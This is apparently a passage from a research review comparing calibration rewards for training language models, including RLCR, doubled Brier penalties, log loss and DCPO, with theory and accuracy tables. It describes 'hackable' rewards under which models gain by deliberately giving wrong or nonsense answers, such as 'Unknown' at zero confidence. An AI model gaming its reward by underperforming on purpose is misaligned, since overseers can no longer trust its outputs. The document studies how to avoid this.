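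Too large a calibration penalty can also make deliberate nonsense score better than an honest attempt. If we double the Brier penalty, the best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, its expected reward is then −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for deliberate nonsense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives correctness a weight of α and calibration a weight of 1 − α, and allows any α from 0 to 1, but the guarantee holds only if α is at least ½.

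### A comparison of calibration rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalize the proof in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They call a reward hackable if a model can sometimes earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A reward that favors honest confidence is not hackable if a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one as the stated confidence approaches zero. RLCR's reward just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0 at that limit. A reward with a doubled Brier penalty does not, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. Log loss also fails the condition, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit.

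Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about several documents, some of which may be missing, and DeepMath contains mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on each dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
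| With Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the incentive to give up is strongest. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on the hard questions of another mathematics set, BigMath, accuracy was almost the same with the doubled penalty (31.9%) as with a reward for right answers only (32.3%), so a bad incentive doesn't always take effect within a training run. The log loss also did no visible harm when Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about a fifth.

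The hybrid is not hackable, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell by 20 points. Its optimum is right, so something went wrong during training before the model reached it. One possible cause is that the hybrid gives little reward for improving on difficult problems. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns only about 0.1 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under the plain reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since the hybrid lost little accuracy on BigMath's hard questions.

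### The claimed gradient conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration fundamentally conflict. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident on average and that its more confident responses are more often right. Training then reduces average confidence by making the more confident responses rarer, which also lowers accuracy because those responses are more often right.

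This does not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which covers only the best policy and not the steps towards it. As the rain and dry example showed, two terms can have the same optimum and still conflict before the model reaches it.

But the conflict proof leaves out part of the gradient. Suppose half of a model's attempts state a confidence of 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half state 0.7 and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.55, a gap of 0.25. The gap would shrink to 0.20 if the model made only the more confident attempts, and grow to 0.30 if it made only the less confident ones. So shifting toward the more confident attempts improves both accuracy and calibration.

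The proof misses this because it treats accuracy as a constant when it differentiates the calibration loss. If that loss is the squared gap between average confidence c and accuracy a, the full calculation, with the same measure of agreement between gradients, gives

2(c − a) · (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

Correctness is 0 or 1 and confidence lies between 0 and 1, so their covariance cannot exceed the variance of correctness. For an overconfident model, the result is therefore never negative, and the two gradients do not conflict.

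RLCR's reward scores each response separately, but the conclusion is similar. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the penalty favors right answers. It favors wrong answers when confidence is low. At 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. The correctness reward of 1 outweighs this, but a right answer then earns only 0.4 more than a wrong one. At confidence q, the difference is 2q, so RLCR rewards accuracy less than the plain reward does when confidence is below 0.5, and more when it is above.

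### What happened to accuracy

In these comparisons, RLCR was less accurate than training for right answers alone, but the size of the loss varied greatly.

| Study | Model | Test | Right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Three mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
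| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | MATH-500 | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 36.3% | 28.8% |

Each of the differences in the first five rows is small enough to be due to chance. Calibration error in the first row, however, fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

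Part of the loss in the sixth row may come from the prompt. The model trained for right answers scored 60.4% when asked only for an answer, but 57.4% when also asked for its confidence, which is 0.9 points above RLCR. With the second prompt, RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on the two from AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. But the first model had not been trained to state its confidence, so this comparison may favour RLCR.

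Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, trains the reasoning and answer only on correctness and the stated confidence only on calibration. It scored 60.8% on the same tests. Removing this separation lowered accuracy to 57.3%, the most direct evidence that mixing the signals does harm. Calibration error also doubled, from 0.128 to 0.258. Calibration should have improved if the model had been trading accuracy for it, so noisy training signals seem a better explanation.

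Separating the signals does not always help. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation on a model already trained to give right answers. Its accuracy was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's 62.1%, and its calibration was worse.

DCPO's calibration reward is not a proper score either. It penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the response's correctness (0 or 1) and the average correctness of all attempts at the problem. Suppose 70% of attempts are right and the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. The targets are 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average penalty is lowest when the model always states the median target, 0.85, instead of the true probability, 0.7. DCPO still achieved slightly lower calibration error than RLCR, 0.128 compared with 0.139.

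Other groups have also found that RLCR reduces accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that training for right answers raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 32.1% relative to the untrained models, while RLCR raised it by 20.8%. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under RLCR peaked around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. The Brier score measures how closely the model's confidence matches whether its answers are right, so it can improve even when the model gives more wrong answers, if the model assigns them low confidence.

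### The right optimum, but no way to reach it

Reinforcement learning can fail even without a conflict between terms. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration training learns only from the confidence values that the model happens to generate. A model that always outputs 0.95 can't learn that 0.6 would get a higher reward. One small model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used only the values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

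Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that training with a proper score alone can worsen calibration. They trained a model to forecast the winner of American football games from the state of play, using the Brier score to reward each forecast against the game's actual result. The forecast was the model's only answer, so there was no separate correctness reward for the Brier score to conflict with. Calibration got worse because a single result is a very noisy target, and the resulting updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

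In one study, researchers replaced each game's result with the share of past games won from a similar position, and stopped the reward from changing the model's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that forecast without written reasoning was then as well calibrated as the betting market. A model that kept its written reasoning still gave forecasts that followed from that reasoning. So when accuracy falls after someone adds a coherence term, the cause may be noise in the reward, and cleaner targets may help more than removing the term.
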